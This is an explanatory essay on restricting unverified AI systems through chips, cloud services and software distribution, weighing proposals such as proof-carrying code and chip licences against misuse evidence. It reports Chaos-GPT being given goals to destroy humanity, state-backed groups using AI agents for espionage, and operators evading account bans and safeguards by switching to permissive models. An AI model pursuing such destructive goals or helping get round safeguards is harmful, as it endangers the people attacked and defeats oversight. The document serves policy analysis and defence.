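# Restricting unverified AI systems through chips, cloud services and software distribution

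## What it means to control which AI systems may run

A deployment control limits which AI systems people may run, where they may run them, and who may do so. Most AI regulation requires the companies that build AI to test, document and report. Deployment controls instead act through the chips, firmware, data centres, cloud services, model repositories and app stores that AI systems depend on. The usual argument for them is that people can ignore a rule for developers, but a machine that will not start an unapproved program stops them anyway. Proposals range from the very strict, such as the 2023 proposal by the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro for hardware that runs only code with a proof of safety, to the fairly mild, such as requiring cloud companies to identify their customers.

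### Weights, and why a copy runs anywhere

Today's AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths are numbers called weights. In training, a program sets the weights by feeding the network a very large number of examples and adjusting them whenever the output is wrong. The first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

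Inference is the use of a trained model. When someone types a question, the computer combines the text with the model's weights through a long series of multiplications and additions to produce an answer. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used in training, although newer "reasoning" models, which generate intermediate steps before the final answer, need more per answer than earlier models did.

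An AI system is a model together with the software, tools and permissions it runs with. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. The same model could run behind a content filter on a homework site or in an agent that sends emails and runs code, so a safety test of one system is weak evidence about the other.

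Developers differ in how much of this they hand over. With a closed model, the user sends in text and receives text, and everything else stays on the developer's machines. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights and run them. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines the term more strictly, requiring the developer to supply the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units a model processes), a full account of the model's architecture, and enough code to run it on any input. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight. They are not open source in the usual sense because the developers withheld the training data, but running the models doesn't require that data.

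The items in that definition are also all the software a person needs for inference, so a copied weights file can be run anywhere with suitable hardware. An ordinary weights file is a long list of numbers, and running it doesn't require contacting the developer. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at one byte each, fills 100 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Running it at a useful speed takes a well-equipped workstation or a few data-centre chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concludes that individual copies need so little computing power that finding the computers they run on is extremely difficult. Serving a powerful model to millions of people, however, takes a large data centre.

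A developer that hosts a model can watch for abuse, cut off a customer, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the developer loses all of these powers over a downloaded copy. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says open-weight models have "no undo button". Developers can embed identifying marks that help trace models derived from their own, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes these marks as harder to sustain in open-weight models than in hosted ones. Even when the marks survive, they don't stop a copy from running.

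Closed weights could also be stolen or leaked. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, public case of stolen weights as of December 2025. They estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year, which means that much of the capability is already in files that nobody can recall.

### From the chip factory to the app store

An AI model's weights do nothing until a computer runs them. Each part of that computer, and of the distribution channel that delivered the software to it, has an owner.

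TSMC of Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands builds. Chip design is nearly as concentrated. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* put Nvidia's share of data-centre GPUs, the main type of AI chip, above 90 per cent, based on figures from 2021 to 2023. The designer normally also writes the firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the chip. It can decide which firmware the chip will accept, so it keeps some influence over the chip after selling it.

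The next link in the chain is whoever physically holds the chip. Most users of AI chips rent them from a cloud provider, and a few large companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, dominate that market. Physical possession is the crudest and most dependable control in the chain, because the owner of a data centre can always disconnect a machine from the network or the power supply.

The operating system gives companies more control over phones than over data-centre servers. Those servers mostly run Linux, which is free software that anyone may alter, so no company could block a program for all its users. Apple decides which applications an iPhone will install. Google has begun to require that apps on certified Android devices come from developers registered with it. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*, this requirement has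 applied in four countries since 30 September 2026 and will apply worldwide from January 2027, with a bypass for experienced users. Apple and Google also run the main app stores for their phones.

Open-weight models usually reach users through a model repository, a website that stores and distributes them. The main one is Hugging Face, which NVIDIA agreed to buy in September 2026 for $12.93 billion. NVIDIA counts more than 3 million models and 18 million users on the site. As of 4 December, the purchase was still on course to close in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, would then own the leading site for finding models to run on them. It has promised that the site will stay open to models from every developer and that nobody will need its chips to use it.

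Few AI systems use the whole chain of chips, cloud services and software distribution. A laboratory that trains its own model doesn't need a repository, a company with its own servers can do without the cloud, and people can share copies directly without going through a store. But every system needs a processor, which is the main reason so many proposals focus on chips.

### Hashes and signatures

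A control that approves some software and blocks the rest needs a way to tell files apart. It can use a hash, a short fingerprint that a fixed calculation produces from a file of any size. SHA-256, a common method, turns "hello" into a string of 64 characters that starts with 2cf24dba. It turns "Hello", with a capital letter, into a string that starts with 185f8db3 and has no recognisable similarity to the first. The same file always produces the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

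A digital signature also shows who vouches for a file. The signer keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature from the file's hash. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. If a testing body approves a file of weights and signs its hash, a chip with the body's public key built in could recompute the hash of whatever file the user loads and check it against the signature. The check fails if someone has changed even a single weight.

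A valid signature shows who approved which file, but not whether the approval was deserved. If it covers only the model's weights, it also provides no information about the tools and permissions around them. Any edit to a file changes its hash, so a list of banned hashes blocks only exact copies, whereas a list of permitted hashes blocks every file not on it, including harmless edits of permitted files. Adopting default refusal, the rule that nothing runs unless it is on an approved list, means accepting this drawback.

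### Controlling software, computing power and distribution

Controls on which programs may run take effect on the machine itself, when someone tries to start a program. In an iPhone, for example, a security module lets only legitimate firmware and operating systems load, which in turn helps keep unauthorised applications off the phone, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. When the paper appeared in December 2024, no widely deployed technology could stop an unauthorised person from using an AI chip once an exporter had shipped it. Proposals to change this rely on attestation, a signed statement by a chip about the firmware and software it is running, and on operating licences, signed permissions that expire.

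Control over who has computing power applies earlier, when someone buys or rents chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Know-your-customer checks would add a similar control on rentals by requiring cloud providers to establish who the customer is and what the computers are for. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes such checks as technically straightforward for a single provider but hard to coordinate across many. Because neither measure involves examining the program, both let an approved customer run anything and prevent a refused one from running even a harmless model on those machines.

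The third possibility is to control distribution. A repository can take down a model, and an app store can reject an app that contains one. Bengio and colleagues judge that removing a model from sites such as Hugging Face is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but that a motivated person can still obtain a copy if anyone has stored it or posted it elsewhere. Takedowns slow a model's spread but don't affect the copies people already have.

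A control's place in the chain doesn't determine what kind of control it is. If an operating licence inside a chip lets the holder run any program, it controls only who has computing power. A cloud provider could check its customers' identity, their software, or both. For any proposal, it is more useful to ask whether somebody examines the program, the customer or the download.

Controlling which AI systems may run differs from most AI policy so far. One alternative is to put duties on developers, as the European Union's AI Act does. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and requires developers of such models to assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents. Ansari observes that this threshold, like the other compute-based rules he reviews, relies on figures that developers report themselves, with no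 independent technical way to check them. A second alternative is to build safeguards into a model or system. Companies train models to decline harmful requests and add filters around them, but these safeguards are much easier to remove from an open-weight model than from a closed one. A third is to punish misuse afterwards, which works on people whom a court can reach and who care about the penalty. Meta's licence forbade military use of its open-weight models, but Özcan and colleagues recount that the models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes anyway.

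*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* favours governing AI through computing power, but calls it neither feasible nor desirable to regulate every instance of deployment. It argues that rules on deployment would fail against the most severe risks unless rules on development accompanied them. Part of the reasoning is that regulators could not find every copy of a model. A built-in control that stops unverified models from running would remove the need to find them, but only if it were present in every machine able to run them, including those that people already own.

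### Rogue actors and unverified systems

The terms "rogue actor" and "unverified system" both sound more sinister than they are. A rogue actor is a person, group or state that runs AI in disregard of the rules, whether to do harm or out of indifference to it. An unverified system is an AI system that has not passed whatever check a control requires. Because the first term describes conduct and the second a missing approval, either can apply without the other in practice.

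A terrorist group that wants help with an attack is a rogue actor, but the AI system it uses may be verified. If the group runs an approved model without changing it, the model will pass a signature check, and the only protection left will come from the requirements the model had to meet to be approved.

A hobbyist trains an open-weight model further on his own collection of text and connects it to his email. He means well, but Özcan and colleagues cite research in which ordinary users accidentally weakened a model's safety training this way, often without standard tests revealing it. His altered model is a new file, so it is unverified under any check by hash. He is a rogue actor under the definition above only if the law required him to submit the model for testing and he neglected to, and even then the term is harsh for someone who meant no harm.

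A laboratory has to test an unfinished model before the model can be verified, and testing it means running it. A control that blocks unverified models by default therefore needs an exemption for testing. That exemption would cover some of the most capable and least understood systems. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that a model may be more dangerous while only its developer uses it, if security is poor, because it can more easily reach private code and its own weights.

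Refusing to run unverified models by default would block safe models along with dangerous ones. Most of the 3 million models on Hugging Face are probably safe but unchecked. A small model that sorts photographs of moths, for example, harms no one, and its author has no reason to pay for an evaluation.

How many systems are wrongly allowed or blocked depends on what the check examines. Google's registration scheme for Android confirms who a developer is but does not review what the app does, according to Help Net Security's *Android developers just got a new verification layer* (2026), so it allows a harmful app from a registered developer and blocks a harmless one from an anonymous volunteer. For AI models, there was no agreed check when Özcan and colleagues surveyed the field in July 2025. One company could judge a model too dangerous to release openly, and another could publish the same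 model after minimal evaluation.

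## The argument for running only approved systems

The case for default refusal rests on seven premises, each of which a later section tests.

| | Premise | Tested in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some people, groups or states will run dangerous AI systems. | Who would run an unsafe system, on purpose or by mistake |
| 2 | Rules and penalties will not stop them. | Who would run an unsafe system, on purpose or by mistake |
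| 3 | All of them need infrastructure that a few parties control. | Controlling who gets computing power |
| 4 | Somebody can tell safe systems from unsafe ones. | What "verified" could mean |
| 5 | Those who control the infrastructure can make it refuse unapproved systems. | Chips that refuse unapproved work; Approval laws, model repositories and app stores |
| 6 | The refusal reaches enough of the danger to matter. | Systems beyond the controls, and other defences |
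| 7 | It costs less, in money and in freedom, than other ways of getting the same safety. | Systems beyond the controls, and other defences; Who would hold the power to refuse |

The argument depends on all seven premises. Someone who thinks each is 80 per cent likely, and treats them as independent, should give the whole argument about a 21 per cent chance. That figure understates the argument a little, because most of the premises can be partly true. A cheap control that reaches half the danger may well be worth having. Partial truth helps less with the premise that somebody can tell safe systems from unsafe ones, because if nobody can, approval is no evidence that a system is safe. A stricter check keeps out more of the dangerous systems but also blocks more of the harmless ones.

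### Refusal at every stage

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) gives the fullest statement of the argument. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), machines that match or exceed human abilities in all areas, and illustrates its proposal with a scenario from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group. In it, a terrorist group uses AGI to design a deadly virus and the steps for making it. The group hires a laboratory to synthesise the DNA, releases the virus over a crowded area from drones, and spreads its message through AI-run social media accounts.

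In the world Tegmark and Omohundro want, the plot would fail at every stage. The design program would not produce a design without proof that the design was safe for humans. Data-centre GPUs would not run an AI program unless it was "certified safe", and chip factories would not sell GPUs that lacked the check. The DNA synthesiser and the drones would not operate without their own proofs, and social media would require proof that users were human, so bots could not flood it.

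Only the checks on GPUs and on chip sales are deployment controls. The DNA synthesiser would stop the plot whichever AI system the terrorists used, and even if they used none. The example is therefore good evidence for having several barriers but weaker evidence for the one inside the AI chip, which would be less necessary against this attack if DNA synthesisers were secure. A supporter could answer that nobody can list every machine a capable AI system might misuse, whereas every AI system runs on a processor.

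Tegmark and Omohundro turn to hardware controls because people can already run open-weight models on whatever machines they can get. They mention a Meta model whose weights leaked within a week of reaching academic researchers, and another that an anonymous hacker altered to pursue the goal of destroying humanity. They conclude that "normal political or corporate processes cannot stop these problems". In both cases, developers lost control of a model, though Tegmark and Omohundro report no harm from either.

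They propose a legal duty on every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to ensure that it runs only proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets the safety standards. Society would agree on the standards, and "the enforcement would be fully automated". Operators would be forced to comply by the hardware itself, "not by fear of sanctions from a court". The standards would be global and would vary with the risk, so a program that sorts photographs would presumably face an easy one.

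The proposal doesn't define "sufficiently powerful". If the duty covers only large data centres, it misses workstations that can run a copied model. Extending it to workstations would also cover a great many machines whose owners have nothing to do with advanced AI.

Tegmark and Omohundro would secure nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories first, and then the GPUs that run AGI, the factories that make them and their supply chains. They add that controlling the chip sector could limit how fast the most advanced AI progresses. Slowing everyone down is a separate aim that could still be achieved if nobody could tell safe systems from unsafe ones.

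Tegmark and Omohundro weigh the cost of the scheme against human survival. World output was about $105 trillion in 2023, and they ask whether survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion. The relevant comparison is with other defences, which might provide similar safety for less money, even though few people would refuse to pay those sums to survive. They answer that only proof can guarantee safety, so their argument about cost depends on that claim.

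### Certificates instead of proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro think language models are too messy inside for easy proofs, and expect AI would have to rewrite what the models have learned as ordinary, checkable code. This work is still at an early stage. In *Provably Safe AI*, a November 2025 talk, Tegmark reported that AI tools succeeded in writing formally verified code 82 per cent of the time in one programming language and 27 per cent in another.

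A weaker version of the argument requires only certificates. In slides, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2023) sketched a "certifying digital ecosystem" in which software carries certificates or proofs of safety, hardware requires certified software, and software requires certifying hardware. Because of the last condition, approved programs would not run on a machine that lacked the check, which gives most buyers a reason to accept restricted machines. The requirement would not stop someone who wanted an unrestricted machine in order to run unapproved software.

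A chip that accepts a certificate relies on the testing body that signed it, whereas it can check a proof directly, regardless of who wrote it. Because certificates don't require a proof, testing bodies can issue them using today's tests, even if those tests are flawed.

Russell (2023) returned to the subject in December in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, his evidence to the US Senate. He put the burden on developers to show regulators that a system is safe before they release it. He conceded that "safe" is too vague a requirement for now, so he would start by demanding proof that a system will not do certain plainly unacceptable things, such as copying itself, breaking into other computers, divulging classified information or defaming real people. A system that did any of them would have to be shut down and withdrawn. For open-source systems this would apply to every copy, so each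 copy would have to register itself and include code that lets a regulator terminate it.

That last requirement is hard to meet with software alone, because anyone who has the weights can run them with a program that leaves out the termination code. It would work only if the hardware could not run copies without the code. Russell's statement does refer to a hardware-based proposal for preventing people from deploying unsafe AI, by accident or deliberately.

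### Drugs, weights and chips

Tegmark and Omohundro compare their scheme to drug approval. Before a company may sell a new medicine, it must convince government-appointed experts, such as those at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), that the medicine meets safety standards. The need for approval makes drug companies spend heavily on trials and other safety research, and Tegmark and Omohundro expect a similar side benefit from their scheme. Russell also cites medicines as a model, along with aviation and nuclear power.

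Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examined what drug approval needs to work. They define approval regulation as a regime in which a firm must test a product before going further, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether it may. A drug regulator knows that the product it is regulating is a molecule. It knows which firms are developing drugs, and there are few enough of them to watch. It can see when trials are taking place. It also knows most of what can go wrong and where to look for it. For liver damage, for example, researchers have well-established measurements and statistics.

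AI fits this description badly in several ways. The regulated product is hard to define, because users can retrain a model or connect it to new tools. Carpenter and Ezell also point to deep uncertainty about the possible harms, to risks that may spread from one place to another, and to the number of parties involved in making and using a system.

For deployment controls, the biggest difference between drugs and AI models is that drugs are physical. A factory has to make every dose, using ingredients and equipment that cost money and can attract attention. Someone with one unauthorised copy of a model's weights can make a million identical copies for almost nothing. When the FDA withdraws a drug, pharmacies can stop stocking it and the existing supply runs out or expires, but downloaded weights don't run out or expire.

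Drug companies also have strong commercial reasons to cooperate. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) attributes much of their compliance to being unable to enter the market without approval, whereas large technology firms treat fines as a routine expense. Carpenter and Ezell add that new drugs earn more than old ones, so even a profitable company wants to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next application. Patients also have a reason to stay within the system, since insurers generally pay only for recognised products from licensed providers. Much still falls outside it, including nutritional supplements and cannabis that people grow at home for their health.

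Someone who runs a downloaded model at home is more like the cannabis grower than the drug company. He sells nothing, has no future application for approval to put at risk, and needs no insurer. The large AI developers are more like drug companies, because there are few of them, everyone knows who they are, and they want to sell their products. Drug approval is thus a reasonable template for regulating those developers, but a poor one for regulating everyone who might run a copy of a model.

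An AI chip, however, is a physical product that comes from very few factories and that nobody can copy at home. In this respect it is more like a drug than model weights are, which is a good reason to put the check in the chip. But drug regulators have never had anything like a chip that blocks unapproved software. The record of drug approval therefore shows that societies can put the burden of proof on the seller, but it gives no evidence that automatic enforcement would work.

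The standard of evidence also differs. Regulators approve drugs based on clinical trials, which estimate probabilities. In *Provably Safe AI*, an earlier talk with the same title, Tegmark (2023) explained that by "provable" he meant that the laws of physics would make the harm impossible, not provable "in the weak sense of persuading some judge". No drug has ever met that standard, and certification wouldn't require it.

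A certificate needs to be based on a published standard. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank in Washington, complained in July that evaluations under a White House executive order had created an "FDA for AI" in practice. It said developers had withheld models and later released them without anyone knowing what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. Cato opposes vetting in general, but this complaint should also worry people who favour approval.

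### Where deterrence fails

Fines and prison sentences work by deterrence. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue that deterrence fails against terrorist organisations that are indifferent to punishment and states powerful enough to resist it. They therefore want chips that can enforce rules as well as report on compliance. Their design adds a second processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to AI chips, and it wouldn't need proofs of safety. A chip could, for example, require an unexpired licence for large computations or run a model only with its safeguards in place.

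A terrorist group can't make its own AI chips, so it depends on infrastructure that others control. But a powerful state might make its own chips, or refuse to buy ones that foreigners can restrict. Petrie and colleagues hope to persuade states to accept their devices by opening the design to inspection and letting several states control the rules jointly. They acknowledge that the risks they discuss are speculative to varying degrees and that their devices could govern only the most advanced AI systems.

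Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, apply similar reasoning to training. They want to make dangerous development "not only illegal but logistically and technically infeasible" by limiting the computing power that anyone can put into a training run. If that worked, nobody would have the most dangerous future models to run. A check at the time of use would then matter mainly for existing models and those trained below the limit. Supporters of default refusal therefore have to compare its drawbacks with those of alternatives such as limits on training.

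### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is the source of the argument in a form that applies to any technology. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful), but the urn may also hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half for over a decade.

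Bostrom calls the present arrangement the "semi-anarchic default condition". States can't reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone condemns, the world can't reliably solve its worst collective problems, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

In Bostrom's main thought experiment, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Only a tiny fraction of people would want to use one, but among billions of people that is enough to destroy a great many cities. Deterrence would be inadequate even if the police caught every culprit, because some wouldn't care. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million couldn't be deterred, which would be more than 8,000 people worldwide.

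Bostrom thinks that restricting materials and infrastructure works well against some threats, but not against those whose ingredients are already everywhere. Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, while the ones in his thought experiment need only glass, metal and batteries. Default refusal for AI assumes that computing power is more like enriched uranium than like glass or batteries. That seems about right for the largest systems, which need a data centre full of specialised chips. For a model that fits on a workstation, glass and batteries are the closer comparison, because suitable hardware is already widespread.

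Bostrom's own general remedies are stronger global governance and policing that relies on constant surveillance of everybody. A check inside a chip is much less intrusive, since it monitors programs rather than people.

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that many people in technology believe small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs, computer hacking and other means, but that he had never seen a data series showing such a trend for any of them. He also cited the legal maxim that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that very unlikely, extreme scenarios are a poor basis for policy.

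Bostrom argues that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim that it is true. He also argues that waiting for clear evidence could be fatal, because international agreements can take decades, while a new technology might do its damage within hours or days of the first warning. He suggests building the means of control in advance without fully using them, though he admits that even an idle system would make oppression more likely. Petrie and colleagues' chips would allow something similar, since enforcement on them is optional.

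The point about timing is a good reason not to wait for a disaster before preparing, but it is a poor answer to Hanson's request for evidence, because it could justify preparing for any danger, including dangers that never arrive. The case for building AI controls early needs independent reasons to think that dangerous systems are coming and that many people will be able to run them.

### A thousand operators

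Suppose that N operators each have an independent probability p of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance that all of them avoid disaster is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which rises as N grows. Nobody knows the real probabilities.

| Operators | Risk per operator per year | Chance of at least one disaster in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | about 1% |
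| 1,000 | 0.1% | about 63% |
| 1,000, with a control that stops nine attempts in ten | 0.01% | about 9.5% |
| 10,000, with the same control | 0.01% | about 63% |

Each operator in the first two rows is equally careful, but increasing their number from ten to a thousand turns a small risk of disaster into a likely disaster. The control removes most of the added risk, but it would have to stop 99 attempts in 100 to make a thousand operators as safe as ten. A tenfold increase in the number of operators would cancel its benefit.

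The control also only delays disaster. At 9.5 per cent a year, the chance of at least one disaster over ten years is again about 63 per cent. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, built a more serious model of this kind for a world in which thousands or millions of people can use biotechnology to end civilisation. His model has one number for how lethal the technology is and another for the civilisation's psychology and social conditions. He showed that a civilisation's lifespan is less than 1 divided by the product of these numbers. After 80 times the median survival time, the number of civilisations would have halved 80 times, leaving about one in 10^24.

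The independence assumption makes a large difference. Suppose all 1,000 operators run the same model, and it has a hidden flaw with a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing a disaster everywhere at once. The chance of a disastrous year then falls from 63 per cent to 0.1 per cent, but such a year would bring a thousand disasters. Copycats might also follow a first attack, which would increase the total damage without changing the chance that a first attack happens.

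Failures of the control may not be independent either. A control might work perfectly until someone publishes a way around it. If there is a one in ten chance that this has happened by the start of the first year, the risk for that year is about 6.3 per cent, which is lower than 9.5 per cent. But once the workaround is public, the risk returns to 63 per cent a year until someone repairs the control.

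The calculation also gives every operator the same chance of causing a disaster, which is probably its least realistic feature. Suppose instead that ten determined operators each have a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a year, and the other 990 each have a 0.05 per cent chance. The total risk is still about 63 per cent. A control that stopped all of the 990 but none of the ten would stop 99 per cent of operators and still leave a risk of about 40 per cent. A control meant for rogue actors therefore has to work on determined operators, who will try hardest to avoid it.

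The control may also change how people behave. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković warns that expanded surveillance and policing could radicalise more people and so enlarge the apocalyptic residual, which would raise p in the formula. He names the effect after a character in a Chinese science-fiction novel. The novel is also his main illustration of the effect, so its size in real life is unknown. A check on software would probably provoke less anger than constant surveillance of people.

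The fall from 63 to 9.5 per cent depends on choosing a specific value for p. Bostrom instead thinks that the number of destructive people needed to devastate civilisation could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude (factors of ten), with each order about equally likely. On that assumption, he estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Halving a number lowers it by about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so his figures fit a range of roughly three to six orders. By the same reasoning, a control that cut the number of dangerous operators tenfold would remove between a sixth and a third of the risk.

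## Who would run an unsafe system, on purpose or by mistake

Events since 2023 provide evidence on the first two premises: that some people, groups or states will run dangerous AI systems, and that rules and penalties will not stop them. Spies, criminals and weapons builders have used AI to do harm. Other serious incidents began in testing programmes at well-known AI companies, where nobody intended harm.

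### Deliberate misuse

The altered system that Tegmark and Omohundro mention was Chaos-GPT. In April 2023 an anonymous user took Auto-GPT, a free program that lets a language model plan and carry out a series of tasks, and gave it goals that included destroying humanity. Chaos-GPT searched the web for powerful bombs, posted threats on Twitter and achieved nothing else. The user hadn't changed the weights of the language model, which was OpenAI's and ran on OpenAI's service. Only the goals and the surrounding program were new. The episode is decent evidence that somebody will deliberately give an AI system destructive goals, if only as a stunt.

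By 2025 the misuse was more competent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks by GTG-1002, a group that the company believes with high confidence was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about thirty technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions per attack. The model sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully automatic attacks.

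GTG-1002 used a commercial product on Anthropic's own service and didn't need an unapproved model. Because the group was using that service, Anthropic noticed it in September 2025 and banned its accounts over the next ten days.

A year later, many other groups were working the same way, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026. A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Criminals whom Anthropic links to ShinyHunters, an extortion collective, stole over a terabyte of data from one technology provider. They also took data belonging to about 200 customers of a software company, in a breach where AI agents did nearly all the work. A cell in northern Yemen used Claude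 Code in place of software engineers to write missile guidance software. It test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they aren't typical. Between March 2025 and March 2026, it banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. Some of the people involved had little skill. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding ability who was selling AI-generated ransomware.

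Spies and extortionists were stealing data long before language models, so AI didn't cause all of this damage. Anthropic believes that AI has made such crime faster, larger and more severe. That seems likely, but the company is judging from what it could see of the attackers' work and has no similar group who worked without AI to compare them with.

### Open-weight and altered models

The operations above ran on hosted models, but much of the case for default refusal concerns models that people run on their own machines. There is less public evidence of crime with those models. In one of the clearer examples in Anthropic's report, a researcher in China with links to military institutions used Claude to build software for jamming radars and choosing air-defence targets. Midway through the project, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The researcher also connected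 the software to a second model on an internal network, where Anthropic could not switch it off.

Researchers at the security company SentinelOne examined open models running on computers that anyone could reach over the internet and found hundreds of cases in which someone had explicitly removed the safeguards, according to a news report that MEXC reposted. One of the company's research directors called some of the use "obviously criminal". ThreatDown, a security vendor, counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face in July 2026 whose publishers advertised them as free of guardrails. That count measures the supply of such models, not the intent of the people who download them, some of whom are researchers or novelists whose requests other models refuse.

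Criminals also sell AI services to one another. Rapid7, another security vendor, found that most of these services use either commercial models with a new interface or open-weight models that the sellers have trained further. Transmit Security reports that Google similarly found that some supposedly private criminal models were commercial services underneath. Criminals evidently still value the leading hosted models, since Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes professional operations that exist to provide disguised access to them.

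According to Lawfare, open-weight models can't yet run a whole campaign unaided, but they do speed up the work of expert attackers. Its example of faster work, however, is a single hacker who used two hosted models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. Open-weight models are catching up with hosted ones at hacking, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026).

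Sometimes nobody knows which kind of model the criminals used. In May 2026 Google reported the first case where it believed criminals had used AI to develop an attack on a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the software's maker. The criminals had planned to use the attack on a large scale, but Google's discovery may have prevented that. Google doesn't think the model was its own Gemini, but it could have been another company's hosted model or one running on the criminals' own machine.

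A developer can publish the worst misuse of a model it hosts, but it can't see what people do with private copies. SecurityBuzz's *Criminal AI Is Easier to Find—and Harder to Monitor* points out that the victim's security tools may still detect an attack. Few open-weight cases are known, both because criminals often prefer hosted models and because investigators have fewer ways of finding the ones who don't. Nobody can yet tell how much each cause contributes, and this uncertainty matters for default refusal.

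### Bans and persistence

There is good evidence that penalties won't stop rogue actors who are states or live beyond the reach of a court. In May 2026 Anthropic investigated a platform that gave virologists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Some of the virologists were planning work that could make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Anthropic banned the accounts, helped take down the networks behind the platform and informed governments and other laboratories. The operator had access again within days, and was soon sending more permissive models requests that Claude would have refused.

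A know-your-customer check might have made this harder, but criminals can get around such checks by using a real customer's access. One of the criminals linked to ShinyHunters stole a company's access key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks, during which the service's records would have shown a genuine customer.

However, losing an account is a mild penalty, so these cases show little about the effect of harsher ones. They also leave out everyone the law has deterred, because people who decide against a crime don't appear in crime reports. The evidence shows that a determined minority will carry on, which is enough to support the argument for default refusal, but it doesn't show that penalties are useless.

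A control that pushes people towards weaker AI systems can reduce the danger even if they keep trying. Anthropic describes a researcher who spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters blocked high-risk biology on its stronger models, so the researcher used two of its weakest. Anthropic judges that these gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design.

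### Novices in a laboratory

In Tegmark and Omohundro's example, terrorists use AI to make a virus, and biological weapons are a common example of what an unskilled person might make with an unsafe system. Language models outperform experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, but these tests don't show whether the models can help a novice do the laboratory work. To test this directly, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to do practical work in synthetic biology with or without language models. Earlier public studies of hands-on work had ten participants or fewer, or covered only short tasks. The team registered its analysis plan before it knew which results belonged to which group, and independent judges assessed the outcomes.

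AI gave no visible help on the main outcome. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

This trial is the best public evidence against the idea that a chatbot lets a beginner make bioweapons, but its result is imprecise. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for AI's effect on the success rate runs from a fall of 9 percentage points to a rise of 6. A 6-point rise would have nearly doubled the success rate, and a trial of this size could easily have missed it.

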